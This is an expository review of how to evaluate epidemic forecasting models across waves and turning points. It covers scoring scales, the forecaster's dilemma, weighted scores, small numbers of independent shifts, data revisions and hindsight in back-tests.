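| Same rule, weighted average | 24,773 | 81.8% | 131,529 | 9 of 12 |
| Exponential smoothing (one model) | 25,152 | 52.6% | 53,586 | 6 of 12 |
| Simple average of all ten models | 25,381 | 76.3% | 115,519 | – |
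| Persistence | 26,450 | 73.9% | 100,105 | 5 of 12 |

The best adaptive rule had the lowest mean WIS overall, about 4% lower than that of the simple average, but it beat the simple average in only half of the 12 configurations and came first in none. Simple time-series models came first in nine, including all six with short windows.

Its main advantage was better coverage, which came from having intervals 76% wider than the simple average's. Drawing models at random keeps their disagreement in the forecast, while averaging cancels much of it. Even so, no method's 95% intervals contained 95% of the observed values on average.

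The adaptive weights may also have favored models that fit past data well over models that forecast well. The researchers based the weights on how closely each model reproduced the calibration window, because ten-day windows were too short to divide further. The earlier simulations of early epidemic growth showed that a model can fit the last ten days very well without forecasting the next ten accurately.

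The researchers kept to their plan even though a different choice would have looked better. When they tried other settings afterwards, one lowered the mean WIS of another adaptive rule from about 24,900 to 23,850, below that of every method in the table. They reported this as a sensitivity check and left the main results unchanged.

The design also has limits. It used finalized data, and the main tables average the six windows within each wave, so they show which method did best in a wave but not whether it did so before, at or after the peak.

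### Measuring how quickly a model recovers

Some forecasters care more about how long a model takes to recover from errors than about whether it makes them. *EpiEvolve* tested models in 81 weekly rounds across the 50 US states, for a total of 4,050 forecasts. For each state and week, the models chose one of five labels for the trend in hospital admissions, from a substantial decrease to a substantial increase. They received the correct labels only after making that week's forecasts for all states, so the outcome in one state could not inform the same week's forecast for another.

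The researchers divided the 81 weeks into five periods by dominant variant. They did not give the models this division, but they did give them the public reports on variants that a forecaster at the time would have had. The table compares three versions of a forecaster built on a language model. The static version did not change after June 2021. The retrained version periodically updated its internal parameters. The learning system kept its parameters fixed but stored past forecasts, outcomes and lessons from its errors, and retrieved these before forecasting again.

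| Period | Static version | Retrained version | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 58.7% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Omicron BA.1 | 71.3% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| BA.2 | 64.2% | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| BA.5 | 43.1% | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| BQ.1 | 45.6% | 49.0% | 58.2% |
| Average recovery lag | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

Over the whole test, 62.9% of the learning system's labels were correct, compared with 56.1% of the static version's. The learning system led by about four percentage points in the first three periods and about 13 in the last two, a difference that an average over all 81 weeks would not have shown.

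The researchers first averaged a model's accuracy from the fourth week after a variant change to the end of that variant's period. The recovery lag is the number of weeks until the model's weekly accuracy first reached that average. They then averaged the lags over the four changes.

This definition measures a model against its own later performance, so a model can have a short lag if its accuracy quickly settles at a low level. The static version has a lag of five weeks even though its accuracy after BA.5 never returned to its earlier level. Weekly accuracy also fluctuates, so a single week that is accurate by chance can end the count. The lag is useful only alongside the accuracy in each period.

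To avoid the worst cases, the researchers assigned no lag value to a model whose accuracy after a change settled at less than half of its earlier level. This rule excluded the US COVID-19 hub's ensemble, which they had included for comparison, because it was right only 13.9% of the time in the BA.5 period. Its low score may partly reflect the researchers' conversion of its numerical forecasts into the five labels, since the ensemble's members had not designed their models to predict those labels.

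Another doubt is that the learning system's default settings may have been chosen by looking at the same 81 weeks used to test it. The researchers tried other values for how many past cases the system consulted, how often it drew general lessons, and how large an error triggered the detector. In all three comparisons, the default had the highest accuracy on those weeks. The defaults may simply have been good guesses. Even if they weren't, the gaps were only 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, so the choice of settings could not explain the whole lead over the static version.

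### What a model can carry from one wave to the next

A model that has lived through one peak might learn to expect the next. Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, tested a simple way to do this, which they call epimodulation. It takes the forecasts of any model and shrinks them as the predicted number of patients adds up:

adjusted forecast = original forecast × exp(−θ × sum of forecasts up to that week)

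The correction imitates the growing shortage of susceptible people in the SIR model. For example, if a model predicts 100, 120, 144 and 173 admissions over the next four weeks, the adjusted forecasts with θ = 0.001 are 90, 96, 100 and 101, so steady growth turns into a plateau. With θ = 0, the forecasts stay the same.

The researchers re-estimated θ at every weekly origin, choosing the value that would have most improved the model's earlier forecasts. This follows step four of the procedure, because the correction at each date depends only on earlier data. It also means that the method cannot improve forecasts in a first wave. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, θ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, and the correction then improved the forecasts before the second peak.

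Gibson and colleagues added the correction to three standard statistical models and forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US states and three territories from October 2020 to September 2023. This period included six waves. Average error fell by 8.2% to 12.5%, depending on the model. During the first Omicron wave, in January and February 2022, it fell by 19.0% to 23.3%. The correction also improved the US hub's ensemble by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% before and during peaks.

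A correction of this kind can only lower a forecast, so it helps when a forecast overshoots a peak but makes a missed upturn worse. The Omicron result covers a period that favours the correction, because it starts on 1 January, when the wave was already well under way. The choice of dates therefore matters even within a single wave, and a separate score for December 2021 would show whether the correction made forecasts worse during the rise.

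Gibson and colleagues' figures show small exceptions to their claim that the gains came without a loss of accuracy for any region, period or horizon. One-week forecasts from one of the three models became 2% worse, and that model also lost accuracy in about 6% of places. Most of the benefit came at longer horizons, with errors 11% to 15% lower at four weeks. The benefit also shrank over the three years, so the average for the whole period probably overstates the benefit in a later wave.

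### How little a few shifts prove

These three tests cover many thousands of forecasts but only a few changes in the epidemic. One has three waves, one has four variant boundaries and one has six waves. These are not 13 independent events, because the tests cover the same virus in the same country and overlap in time. All three include the Delta wave of 2021, for example.

As with the US counties described earlier, states that share a wave add less evidence than their number suggests. A standard formula shows how much less. If n forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r between pairs, they are worth about

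n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Adding more places hardly helps, since the result can never exceed 1/r. States still provide some extra information, because a new variant reaches them at different times and meets different levels of immunity. With a correlation of 0.2, the 50 states would be worth nearly five independent ones.

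Back-tests from neighbouring start dates can share most of their data. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, tested whether Google searches help to forecast COVID-19 indicators, and the reverse. They moved a 400-day window forward one day at a time, so each window shared 399 days with the next. They warn against counting these windows as independent replications or basing a significance test on such counts.

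Overlapping windows can make evidence look stronger than it is. In one study, adding searches for "covid test" to forecasts of the share of positive tests changed the pattern of errors in the same direction in 72% of 435 windows. The data cover 834 days, enough for only two windows that do not overlap, so the roughly 313 windows that agree are not independent pieces of evidence.

The safest unit to count is therefore the shift itself. Suppose a model handles every one of n independent shifts, by a standard that the researcher fixed in advance, such as beating the baseline over the following eight weeks. If its true failure rate on such shifts is f, the probability of this clean record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce the record at least 5% of the time is

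f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails on 53% of regime changes would still have about a 5% chance of handling four in a row.

| Independent shifts, all handled | Failure rate that remains possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the model fails on one of the four, the bound rises to 75%. These figures are the highest failure rates that the test cannot rule out, not estimates of how often the model fails.

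Comparisons between two models across four shifts are just as limited. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win at any shift, and a given model would win all four with a probability of 1/16, or about 6%. Even that result would not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance. A researcher who instead treated 50 states at four shifts as 200 independent comparisons would find almost any consistent lead highly significant.

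The bound also assumes that future shifts resemble past ones. A model's accuracy through four new variants is not evidence of how accurate it would be through a lockdown or a change in hospital reporting. Even four variants of the same virus may not be independent samples, because earlier variants affected the population's immunity to later ones.

Waiting for 59 real shifts is not practical. A researcher can add a few by including other countries whose shifts had separate causes, or other diseases with long records, but the sample then becomes less relevant to the original task. Results from a few shifts are still useful for finding faults, because one clear failure shows that a model can fail in that situation, and examining its forecasts may help explain why.

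### Simulated regime changes

Researchers can simulate as many regime changes as they want. If a model handled 1,000 independent simulated changes without a failure, the same formula would put its failure rate below 0.3%, but only for changes like those in the simulator.

Dudlev, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, describe a collection of 500,000 simulated outbreaks. For each one, the data include the true infections and reproduction number as well as the incomplete, delayed counts that a health agency would see. Interventions can start on a set date, or start after infections pass a threshold and end when infections fall below a lower one. A researcher can rerun an outbreak and change only the timing or strength of an intervention, which is impossible with a real epidemic.

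By default, though, the software discards outbreaks that die out immediately and runs them again. The data therefore contain fewer outbreaks with a reproduction number near 1 or only a few initial infections than the simulation's assumptions imply. A model tuned on these outbreaks may treat small clusters as likely to grow, and would then tend to raise false alarms. A researcher testing for false alarms can change the simulator's settings for the minimum number of infections.

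Simulation is especially useful for finding out why a model fails. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) generated 50 SIR epidemics in which cases grow exponentially until an intervention brings them down. They showed language models 60 steps of the rising phase, as numbers without labels, and asked for quantile forecasts up to 210 steps ahead. They repeated the test with series that grew linearly before a similar drop.

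More capable models made worse forecasts on the epidemics, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and forecast accuracy. On the straight-line series the correlation was +0.61, so the drop alone did not cause the problem. Real epidemics would not have provided such a clean comparison. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and raised their upper quantiles to follow it, which greatly increased their error when the intervention came.

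Many simulated tests are circular because the data come from the same equations the forecasting model assumes, as with Hong and colleagues' behaviour model. Yu and colleagues simulated 100 epidemics for each of several patterns of abrupt change and measured how quickly different methods detected that the reproduction number had crossed 1. Their own method took a median of one time step after a single change, while two standard tools took six and eight. But all the data followed the equation their method relies on, and the correct timing of transmission was supplied.

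In a harder and more informative test, the researchers simulated two changes and replaced many of the counts with zeros, as can happen when testing is scarce. The median delay of their method rose from one step to five, while one of the standard tools still took six steps, so most of the method's advantage had depended on good reporting. The test also covered only estimates of the reproduction number, and a quick estimate does not guarantee a good forecast.

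One remedy is to generate the data from a different model. Su and colleagues' method assumes immunity wears off, but they also tested it on simulated epidemics with permanent immunity and on others with a delay before infected people become infectious. In one scenario, Temfack and Wyse went further by generating cases from a model without compartments, in which each past case raises the expected number of new ones, and then estimating the epidemic with a compartmental model. Such tests show whether a method still works when an assumption is wrong, but they cover only the wrong assumptions that someone thought to include.

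Real data are still needed to find out whether a simulated weakness matters. Merrill and colleagues found the same reversal in COVID-19 cases from 60 countries, which they selected because a regime change occurred, and in 1,339 seasonal measles records from US states between 1928 and 1962, which they did not select for that reason. But in the measles data, more capable models were better at two weeks and became worse only at 12 weeks or more, well beyond the horizons that forecast hubs use. The reversal did not appear in influenza data from recent US seasons. They attribute this to influenza's milder growth, which leaves less room for a forecast to overshoot.

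## How should scores from calm and turbulent dates be combined?

Forecast errors in calm weeks and at turning points differ greatly in size, so their average can mislead. Small advantages in 50 calm weeks can hide one dangerous failure at a turning point, or one week at the height of a wave can outweigh a year of forecasts made while numbers were low. The result depends on the error scale and the mix of dates in the back-test.

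### Counting patients or measuring growth

On the natural scale, the WIS and the absolute error are in units of patients, so large outbreaks and peak weeks dominate the average. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. If a forecast starts from the latest count and looks t weeks ahead, then

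|log(forecast) − log(outcome)| = t × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

where both rates are averages over the t weeks. The starting level cancels out, so the same mistake about growth costs the same in a village as in a capital city.

The two scales can rank models differently. In the table, two models forecast admissions in a small outbreak and a large one.

| Outbreak | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Error in patients, A | Error in patients, B | Log error, A | Log error, B |
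|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 20 | 36 | 20 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Large | 4,000 | 3,600 | 3,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Average | | | | 210 | 502 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Model A scores better on the natural scale, which measures errors in patients, while Model B scores better on the log scale. The small outbreak has little effect on the natural scale. Even if Model A had predicted no patients there, its average error would have risen only from 210 to 220. A national planner counting beds might reasonably prefer Model A, while an agency that wants to catch outbreaks early might prefer Model B.

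The same contrast appears between the phases of a single epidemic. Bosse and colleagues scored seven models from the European COVID-19 hub on both the natural and log scales, using forecasts for 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022. Forecasts that kept rising after a peak added most to the total on the natural scale, while missed upswings from low levels counted for more on the log scale. For cases two weeks ahead, the ensemble's weighted interval score on the natural scale was about 7.5 times as high for each tenfold increase in the predicted median, while its log-scale score fell slightly.

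For any single forecast, the models usually ranked similarly on both scales, but their rankings by average score differed considerably. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales. On the log scale, one model that often overshot did better on case forecasts, while the baseline did worse because its intervals often included zero, which made them extremely wide in relative terms.

*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* found a similar pattern in England. Errors measured in numbers of patients were largest around the peaks of waves, while errors on the log scale were largest around both peaks and troughs. Units can also affect conclusions about forecast horizons. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI models on simulated epidemics, forecasts under vaccination were less accurate at the longer horizon when the researchers scored them in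 people rather than in normalised units.

The log scale also distorts scores at very low counts. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers usually add 1 to every count. Forecasting one patient when seven arrive then receives the same penalty as forecasting 1,000 when about 4,000 arrive. Adding 10 instead of 1 cuts the penalty for the small miss by more than two thirds and barely changes the penalty for the large one.

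Researchers also need to take logarithms of the counts before scoring, because Bosse and colleagues show that taking the logarithm of the score afterwards rewards overconfident forecasts. They recommend using the log scale alongside the natural scale, and suggest that users could combine the two with explicit weights.

### How often the epidemic turns

On any scale, the average score also depends on how many test dates are turning points. Suppose weekly admissions have grown by 20% a week and now stand at 1,440. For two weeks ahead, a trend forecast gives 2,074 and a persistence forecast gives 1,440.

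| What happens | Outcome | Trend forecast, error | Persistence, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues | 2,074 | 0 | 634 |
| The epidemic turns | 1,300 | 774 | 140 |

On the turns alone, persistence is far better. But the average over all such dates depends on how common turns are.

| Share of dates that are turns | Trend forecast, average error | Persistence, average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 77 | 585 |
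| 1 in 5 | 155 | 535 |
| 1 in 2 | 387 | 387 |
| All | 774 | 140 |

The trend forecast has the lower average error whenever fewer than half the dates are turns. The break-even point is exactly half because the better forecast's error is smaller by 634, the gap between the two forecasts, on both calm dates and turns. It is also half on the log scale. With squared errors, which penalise large misses more, persistence becomes better once turns make up more than 41% of dates.

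This matters for a back-test that deliberately places many origins around a regime change. If half its origins lead to turns, the two forecasts tie at 387. But if only one date in ten leads to a turn in practice, they tie only because of how the origins were chosen. The researcher can correct this by averaging the scores within each group of dates and weighting each average by how often such dates occur in practice, which brings the scores back to 77 and 585.

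Nobody knows precisely how often turning points occur, because epidemics provide so few independent ones. Researchers can instead report what share of dates would have to be turning points for the ranking of forecasts to reverse. If the plausible range is 5% to 20%, a ranking that reverses at 50% is secure because it holds across the whole range, but a reversal at 10% would leave the ranking uncertain.

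### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the dates that mattered most gives a forecaster a reason to predict disaster every time, because false alarms fall on dates that nobody scores. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, using a simulation in which they knew the best possible forecast.

Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise, and the noise accounted for two thirds of the variance. The perfect forecast equalled the predictable part. An "extremist" forecast always added 2.5 to the predictable part, which is two and a half standard deviations of the outcome. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecast had an average error of 0.64 and the extremist forecast 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist forecast had the lower error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

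Outcomes in the top 5% usually get there partly by luck. In this simulation, they average about 2.1, of which only about 0.7 is predictable. Even a forecast that gets the predictable part exactly right therefore looks much too low on the selected dates. This bias shrinks when outcomes are highly predictable, but turning points are hard to predict, so it is probably serious for epidemics.

Splitting the dates into groups does not remove the bias. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating forecasts by their outcomes distorts the evaluation of even a well-calibrated forecaster. In the simulation above, the perfect forecast would look too low in the group with high outcomes and too high in the group with low outcomes.

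Epidemiologists often report results by phase in this way. They usually label a week as growth, peak or decline using later data, as Lopez and colleagues did for US COVID-19 cases. These results help describe where forecasts went wrong, but they are a poor basis for choosing a model because a forecaster doesn't know at the time which label the week will receive.

*Early warning of Mpox outbreaks in U.S. jurisdictions using Lasso Vector Autoregression* (2026) introduces error measures that weight weeks by their outcome instead of selecting dates. Each week's weight equals the rise in cases since the week before, or zero if cases fell. This emphasis is sensible because health departments most urgently need to act when incidence is rising. But suppose that cases stand at 100, with a 90% chance of falling to 80 and a 10% chance of rising to 150. Errors in a falling week get no weight, so the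 best strategy under these measures is to predict 150 every time.

The bias can also favour forecasts that are too low. PreventionWeb reports that epimodulation, a correction that can only lower a forecast, made hospital admission forecasts up to 55% more accurate during epidemic peaks. Choosing dates because a peak occurred favours such a method.

### Phases a forecaster can recognise at the time

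Researchers can compare calm and turbulent periods fairly by defining them with information available when each forecast was made. For example, they could group all dates on which admissions had grown by at least 15% in each of the previous two weeks. This group would include dates when growth continued as well as dates when the epidemic turned. Lerch and colleagues note that it is also sound to group dates by the forecast itself, such as every date on which a model predicted a rise.

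Suppose 30 origins meet the 15% rule. In 20 of them, growth has been steady, and two of those lead to a turn. In the other ten, growth has begun to slow, and six of those lead to a turn. With the same errors as in the example above, the averages are as follows.

| Phase at the origin | Share that turned | Trend forecast, average error | Persistence, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing steadily | 2 of 20 | 77 | 585 |
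| Growing, but more slowly | 6 of 10 | 464 | 338 |

A hospital could act on this result by following the trend forecast until growth slows and then switching to persistence. The finding that persistence is better at turns would not help, because the hospital would not know that a turn had come. As with start dates, the researcher should fix the rule in advance and apply it to the data available at each origin.

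### Giving more weight to high outcomes

Sometimes a planner really does care mainly about large surges. A threshold-weighted score emphasises them without rewarding false alarms. It starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which the WIS approximates:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome y was at most z and 0 otherwise. The weight w(z) depends on the level of admissions, not the date, so every date still counts, including those when admissions stayed low. A planner might set w(z) to 1 above a hospital's capacity and 0 below.

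*Weighted scoring rules*, a page in the documentation of the scoringrules software library, explains that this version can be calculated by raising every forecast and outcome value below the threshold to the threshold before scoring. A researcher can do the same to the outcome and each quantile of a hub forecast, then calculate the WIS as usual.

With a threshold of 1,800, the persistence forecast of 1,440 in the earlier example becomes 1,800, and the trend forecast stays at 2,074. If growth continues, persistence has an error of 274 and the trend forecast has none. If the epidemic turns, the outcome of 1,300 also becomes 1,800, so persistence has no error and the trend forecast has an error of 274. A forecaster who predicted 2,074 every week would also have an error of 274 in each calm week, so the score now penalizes constant alarms.

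In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a threshold-weighted score ranked the perfect forecast first again, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist forecast. But a forecast that ignored the predictable part of each outcome and gave the same distribution every time scored 0.019. The score put so much weight on rare outcomes that it barely distinguished this uninformed forecast from the perfect one.

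Lerch and colleagues also found that significance tests using ordinary scores were often better than those using weighted scores at detecting which of two forecasts was correct, even when extremes were the focus. A threshold-weighted score can therefore require many more surges than an epidemic record contains. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes other weighted scores and software to calculate them, but choosing a different score does not solve the shortage of surges.

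### Plotting the lead over time

Another remedy is to leave the dates in order and plot the difference between two models' scores. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed a formal version, the fluctuation test. For each date, the researcher takes a window of m forecasts around it and calculates

F = (sum of score differences in the window) / (σ̂ × √m)

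where σ̂ is an estimate of how variable the differences are, allowing for correlation between neighbouring dates. The plot includes boundary lines that F would rarely cross anywhere if the two models were equally good throughout. Because the lines allow for a search over all the windows, a researcher cannot produce a significant result just by picking the most favourable one.

*Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (2007), an earlier draft by the same economists, simulates a case where two models look about equal on average. The plot shows that one was better at the start and the other at the end.

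Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives a real example from forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. A forecast based on interest rates had a mean squared error of 0.0249, slightly higher than the 0.0245 of a random walk, the equivalent of persistence. But the interest-rate forecast had been better in the mid-1980s, before it lost its advantage.

Averaging can also hide a single model's errors. Rossi found that the US Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts were too low in the 1970s and mostly too high afterwards. These errors cancelled out, so a standard test showed no sign of bias (p = 0.81), but a version of the test that followed the forecasts over time did detect bias. An epidemic model that is too low on the way up and too high on the way down could pass the standard test for the same reason.

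In the ten-week hospital example from earlier, the growth and flat forecasts had nearly equal average errors. Over successive four-week windows, the average difference in error (growth minus flat) was 2.8, 2.5, −8.3, 3.8 and −3.5. The forecast with the smaller error changed three times across the five windows, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer either one.

The fluctuation test suits epidemics less well than the plot does. According to Rossi, the test is designed for small, continuous changes in relative accuracy, and a related test suits large, sudden ones. A turn in an epidemic may affect scores for only three or four weeks. A long window averages those weeks with calm ones, and a short window leaves very few forecasts to test. The plot is worth publishing because it shows whether a model's lead recurs in every wave or comes from a single wave.

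*Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, by Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, shows that when the difference in accuracy between two models changes over time, the standard test of equal average accuracy becomes far too conservative in long series. The test may then show no significant difference even when one model is better on average.

### Worst dates beside the mean

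The mean error doesn't show how bad the worst forecast was. When one date in ten is a turning point, the trend forecast has a much lower mean error than persistence (77 against 585) but a higher worst error (774 against 634). Reporting both figures lets a hospital decide how much extra risk it will accept for better forecasts in most weeks.

The direction of the worst error also matters. A hospital might well prefer the trend forecast's worst error, which would leave 774 beds empty, to the smaller one from persistence, which would leave 634 patients without a bed.

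Researchers shouldn't choose a model by its worst date alone. That date is known only afterwards, so choosing this way brings back the forecaster's dilemma and favours models with extremely wide intervals. The worst error also tends to grow with the number of dates, so comparing models tested on different numbers of dates is unfair. It may also come from a single faulty hospital report. Naming the date and showing each model's forecast for it makes such problems easier to spot.

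### Peak timing, peak size and direction

A flat line at the average can get better weekly scores than a forecast that predicts the epidemic curve exactly but a week late, even though the flat line misses the curve's shape completely.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | – |
| One week late | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 117 |
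| Flat | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 92 |

The flat line has the lower average error because the late forecast is too low before the peak and too high after it. But the late forecast predicts the peak's height exactly, while the flat line is 225 patients too low at the peak and shows no rise or fall. A planner would almost certainly find the late forecast more useful.

Researchers therefore also measure features of the whole curve. For Tabataba and colleagues, the peak value is the highest weekly count and the peak time is the week when it occurs. They also define the take-off as the first time the slope passes a threshold, which they set at 150 for influenza, measuring the slope over two weeks. The speed of the epidemic is

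(peak count − starting count) / (peak week − starting week)

Timing errors should be averaged both with their sign and as absolute values. The signed average shows whether a model tends to predict the peak too early or too late, and the absolute average shows how far off it typically is. If a model puts the peak three weeks early one winter and three weeks late the next, its average signed error is zero, but its average absolute error is three weeks. Su and colleagues report both averages for peak timing and peak size.

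The date on which a forecaster predicts the peak also matters. *Chimeric Forecasting* (2024) tested influenza forecasts that combined human judgement with a computational model at three times: four weeks before the observed peak, at the peak and four weeks after it. On average, the combined forecasts of peak week and peak size beat those of a control model at all three times. Before the peak, they did about as well as human judgement alone.

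Nobody knows that a peak is four weeks away until it has happened. Scoring every season's forecast on the same calendar date, such as the first Wednesday in December, avoids choosing dates with hindsight. This works for influenza because nearly every winter has a peak. COVID-19 waves are less regular, so a test of COVID-19 forecasts must also include dates that no peak followed.

A forecast that gets the direction right can be useful even when its timing is wrong. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that the first Omicron wave peaked one to two weeks earlier than predicted. The prediction that it would peak and then decline within weeks was still reassuring while absent workers were disrupting supply chains. Later, the ensemble correctly forecast a rise while cases were still falling, which a persistence forecast cannot do. Health officials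 found this forecast particularly useful.

How often a model predicts the right direction is a weak measure by itself. If admissions rise in 14 of 20 weeks, a model that always predicts a rise is right 70% of the time but misses every downturn. It is more informative to report both the share of reversals the model predicted and the share of its predicted reversals that were false alarms. If 100 dates include four reversals and a model predicts ten, three of them correctly, it has predicted 75% of the reversals, but 70% of the reversals it predicted were false alarms.

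### When is a forecast useful to a hospital?

None of these measures takes account of what a hospital can do with a forecast. Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, start from the size of error that a hospital could absorb, which they call δ. For a single predicted number,

score = the smaller of |forecast − outcome| / δ and 1

A score of 0 is perfect, and any error of δ or more scores 1, meaning the forecast was useless. The interval version scores each interval the same way and averages the results with the score for the median.

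Marshall and colleagues tested the idea on daily forecasts of COVID-19 bed occupancy at 42 Maryland hospitals, ranging from 30 to 919 beds, from July 2021 to July 2022. They set δ to each hospital's average daily change in bed capacity, ignoring days without a change, multiplied by the number of days ahead. If a hospital's capacity typically changes by three beds a day, δ is 21 for a forecast seven days ahead. When that hospital prepares for 60 patients and 70 arrive, the score is 10/21, or 0.48. If 100 or 200 arrive, the score is 1.

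Forecasts reached the limit of uselessness much more often during the Omicron wave, from 14 November 2021 to 15 May 2022, than before or after it. Forecasts 14 days ahead were less certain than those two days ahead, yet they generally scored better because hospitals had more time to correct a mistake, which an ordinary WIS would not reflect.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers define δ. A hospital may have changed its capacity slowly because it had no need to go faster, and the method would underestimate how large an error that hospital could absorb. Marshall and colleagues used a different rule for US states, based on the larger changes in capacity that each state had made before. With this rule, they found that the COVID-19 hub ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts were substantially less useful during both surges and declines, and that usefulness varied more over time than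 between states.

Unlike the WIS, this score is not proper, so forecasters may improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. For instance, once an error exceeds δ, a larger error does not worsen the score. Marshall and colleagues therefore recommend the score for judging past forecasts, not for ranking competing models or building ensembles.

The score also penalizes an empty bed and a missing bed equally. A cost–loss analysis instead weighs the cost of preparing against the loss from being unprepared. If opening a ward costs 100,000 dollars and lacking it in a surge costs 500,000, the hospital should open it whenever the chance of a surge exceeds one in five. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) scored epidemic forecasts by their value for such decisions. It found no clear relationship between that value and the models'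 original ranking on a version of the logarithmic score, partly because the value depends on whether a forecast is too high or too low.

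## How much does a test on past data benefit from hindsight?

A back-test should give a model only the information a forecaster had on the start date. Cutting off the data at that date does not guarantee this, because health authorities may have corrected the earlier numbers since then, the modeller knows how the epidemic continued, and a language model may have learned about it from its training text. Few studies have measured how much this hindsight improves forecast scores. In one careful comparison, corrected data improved average scores by up to 10%, enough to change the ranking of the models.

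### Counts that change after publication

The latest counts are usually incomplete, as they were for the December 2025 influenza forecast. If the previous week's count is complete, then

apparent growth factor = true growth factor × c

where c is the share of the latest week's admissions that hospitals have reported so far. If c is 0.8, an epidemic that is growing by 25% a week looks flat, because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. A model that extends the latest growth rate would then miss the surge in live use, but it would look accurate in a back-test on the final data.

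If the share of the final count reported so far, c, is always 0.8, a forecaster who knows this can correct the latest count by dividing it by c. This correction is harder when c changes, for example over a holiday. If the apparent growth factor drops from 1.25 to 1, the epidemic may have levelled off, or hospitals may have reported late. Late reports are especially troublesome around a possible turn because they can be mistaken for a real change in growth.

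McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, measured the advantage of using finalized data. They forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead in 306 US hospital regions, starting from each day between 9 June and 31 December 2020. Their basic model used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. Five other versions each added one indicator, such as the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms. For each start date, they trained the models once on the version of the data available that day and once on finalized data.

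The finalized data improved average scores by up to 10%. That is a large error for this task, because even the best model beat the persistence baseline by only about 20%, and by about 10% for forecasts three weeks ahead.

The ranking changed because authorities and companies revise some series more than others. Two indicators used insurance claims from different sources to measure nearly the same thing, visits for COVID-like symptoms. They performed about equally well with finalized data, but with the vintages, one added almost nothing to the basic model, probably because its recent values changed so much after publication.

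Revisions to the case counts were harder to anticipate. In October 2020, the reported case rate around Charlotte, North Carolina, spiked. A correction on 19 October lowered the rate and also changed earlier values. A forecaster working on 18 October would have seen a surge that had largely disappeared from the data a day later.

McDonald and colleagues made one exception to their rule, for Google searches for loss of smell or taste. The indicators helped most when cases were flat or falling, and only these searches improved the forecasts on average when cases were rising. Google did not publish the series until September 2020, and its figures arrived at least a week late for the rest of the year. The researchers used the final values as if they had been available without delay, arguing that the delay was avoidable. Their result suggests that the searches contain useful information, but it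 does not show that a forecaster in 2020 could have used them to catch an upturn.

### A model built after the event

Using the right data vintage doesn't remove the modeller's hindsight. Anyone who tests a model on December 2021 today knows that Omicron arrived and can add a fast-growing second variant, which will make the model appear to predict the wave.

Suppose a country has 1,000 cases a week. An old variant causes 900 of them and is declining by 10% a week, while a new one causes the other 100 and is growing by 60% a week. Total cases fell by about 6% in the latest week. The table shows what different models predict for four weeks ahead.

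| Model | Assumed share of new variant | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One variant, extending the latest trend | – | 785 |
| Two variants | 5% | 951 |
| Two variants | 10% (correct) | 1,246 |

Only the last model predicts that cases will be higher than they are now. To build it, the modeller had to know that the new variant mattered, how fast it was growing and how common it already was. In a back-test, the modeller can easily look all of this up.

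The spread of the Alpha variant was much less clear to forecasters in Germany in February 2021 than it is in hindsight. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that the national public health institute had described a continuous increase in the variant's share, but warned that the way laboratories chose samples might have biased its figures. The forecasting teams repeatedly discussed whether to model the variant. Two of the teams forecasting for Germany began modelling it on 1 March, two days after the upturn became apparent in the case data. One of their models then went from giving the most optimistic forecast in the group to giving the most pessimistic. Testing that revised model on data from mid-February would probably produce an early warning that the team did not give at the time.

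Adding the variant to the model was a good decision because later forecasts had to include it, but the wave that prompted the change cannot also be evidence that the new model predicts such waves.

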